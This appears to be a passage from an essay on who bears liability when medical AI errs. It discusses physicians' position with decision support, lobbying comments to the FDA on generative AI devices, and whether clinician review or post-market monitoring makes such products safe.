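Real cases fit this idea less well. The Tempe crash is only a partial example, because an attentive driver would probably have had time to brake. In the Miami case, the jury also held the manufacturer liable. Robot-assisted surgery is usually a poor example, since the surgeon controls every movement. The idea applies better if a robotic arm moves without a command, or if a hospital pressures a surgeon to operate after too little training.

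Decision support falls in between. A doctor who accepts a wrong recommendation has formal authority over the decision but often no good way to tell that it is wrong. Medical Economics' *Are physicians responsible for AI errors?* (2025) calls this a "no-win" position, in which physicians answer for AI-assisted decisions they may not fully understand. Removing their liability would not solve the problem by itself, because it would also remove a reason to check. The malpractice cases also suggest that if the doctor was not negligent and the patient can't prove a defect, the patient may bear the loss.

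### Developers or doctors

The FDA's discussion paper set off a lobbying dispute over this question. The agency had received more than 500 comments by the end of the comment period in October 2026, or soon after, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Groups representing health care providers want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, mainly on the grounds that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them, according to Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*.

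ATA Action, which lobbies for telemedicine, also supports manufacturer accountability. But *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the group wants the FDA to compare AI with the care patients would get without it, which in rural areas may be a wait of months or no care. This comparison is sensible for deciding whether to allow a product, but it doesn't justify denying compensation to a patient injured by an avoidable defect.

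The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that the FDA should consider, when rating a product's risk, whether a qualified person reviews the output before anyone acts on it. The Chamber warns that badly calibrated rules could delay useful products and discourage investment, and that sharp boundaries between risk categories would lead companies to design around them. It is arguing for lighter duties on makers, not asking that doctors be held responsible for errors. In practice, though, a regulator that relies more on clinicians as a safeguard makes it easier to blame them when that safeguard fails.

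Whether a human reviewer makes a product safer is an empirical question. The Chamber's argument is strong only for products whose makers have shown, rather than assumed, that clinicians catch most of the errors.

The two sides had disagreed about monitoring in an earlier round of comments. In December 2025, the hospital association AHA asked the FDA for standards under which vendors and developers would evaluate devices after hospitals start using them. Mark Leahey, who heads a manufacturers' group, argued that locked models, which don't change by themselves, may carry lower risk and may not need such monitoring, according to MedTech Dive. Kopanitsa's results are evidence against this, since all four locked models in that study became less accurate.

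The providers' argument has limits too. A manufacturer can best detect a flaw that affects every site, but may not know that one hospital's laboratory results arrive late or that its scanners are new. Epic's sepsis model, for example, needed very different thresholds at different health systems. The radiologists' association ACR has itself stressed local acceptance testing, which is a job for hospitals. Medmarc's *FDA Seeks Feedback on Oversight of Generative Artificial Intelligence* reports that the FDA paper also suggests health care institutions, insurers and standards bodies might share the monitoring.

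The FDA can decide what manufacturers must test and report, but state courts mostly decide who compensates an injured patient. The FDA's requirements would still affect those cases. If a manufacturer had to measure how often clinicians catch its product's errors, a patient's lawyer could find out whether the manufacturer knew that clinicians missed many of them.
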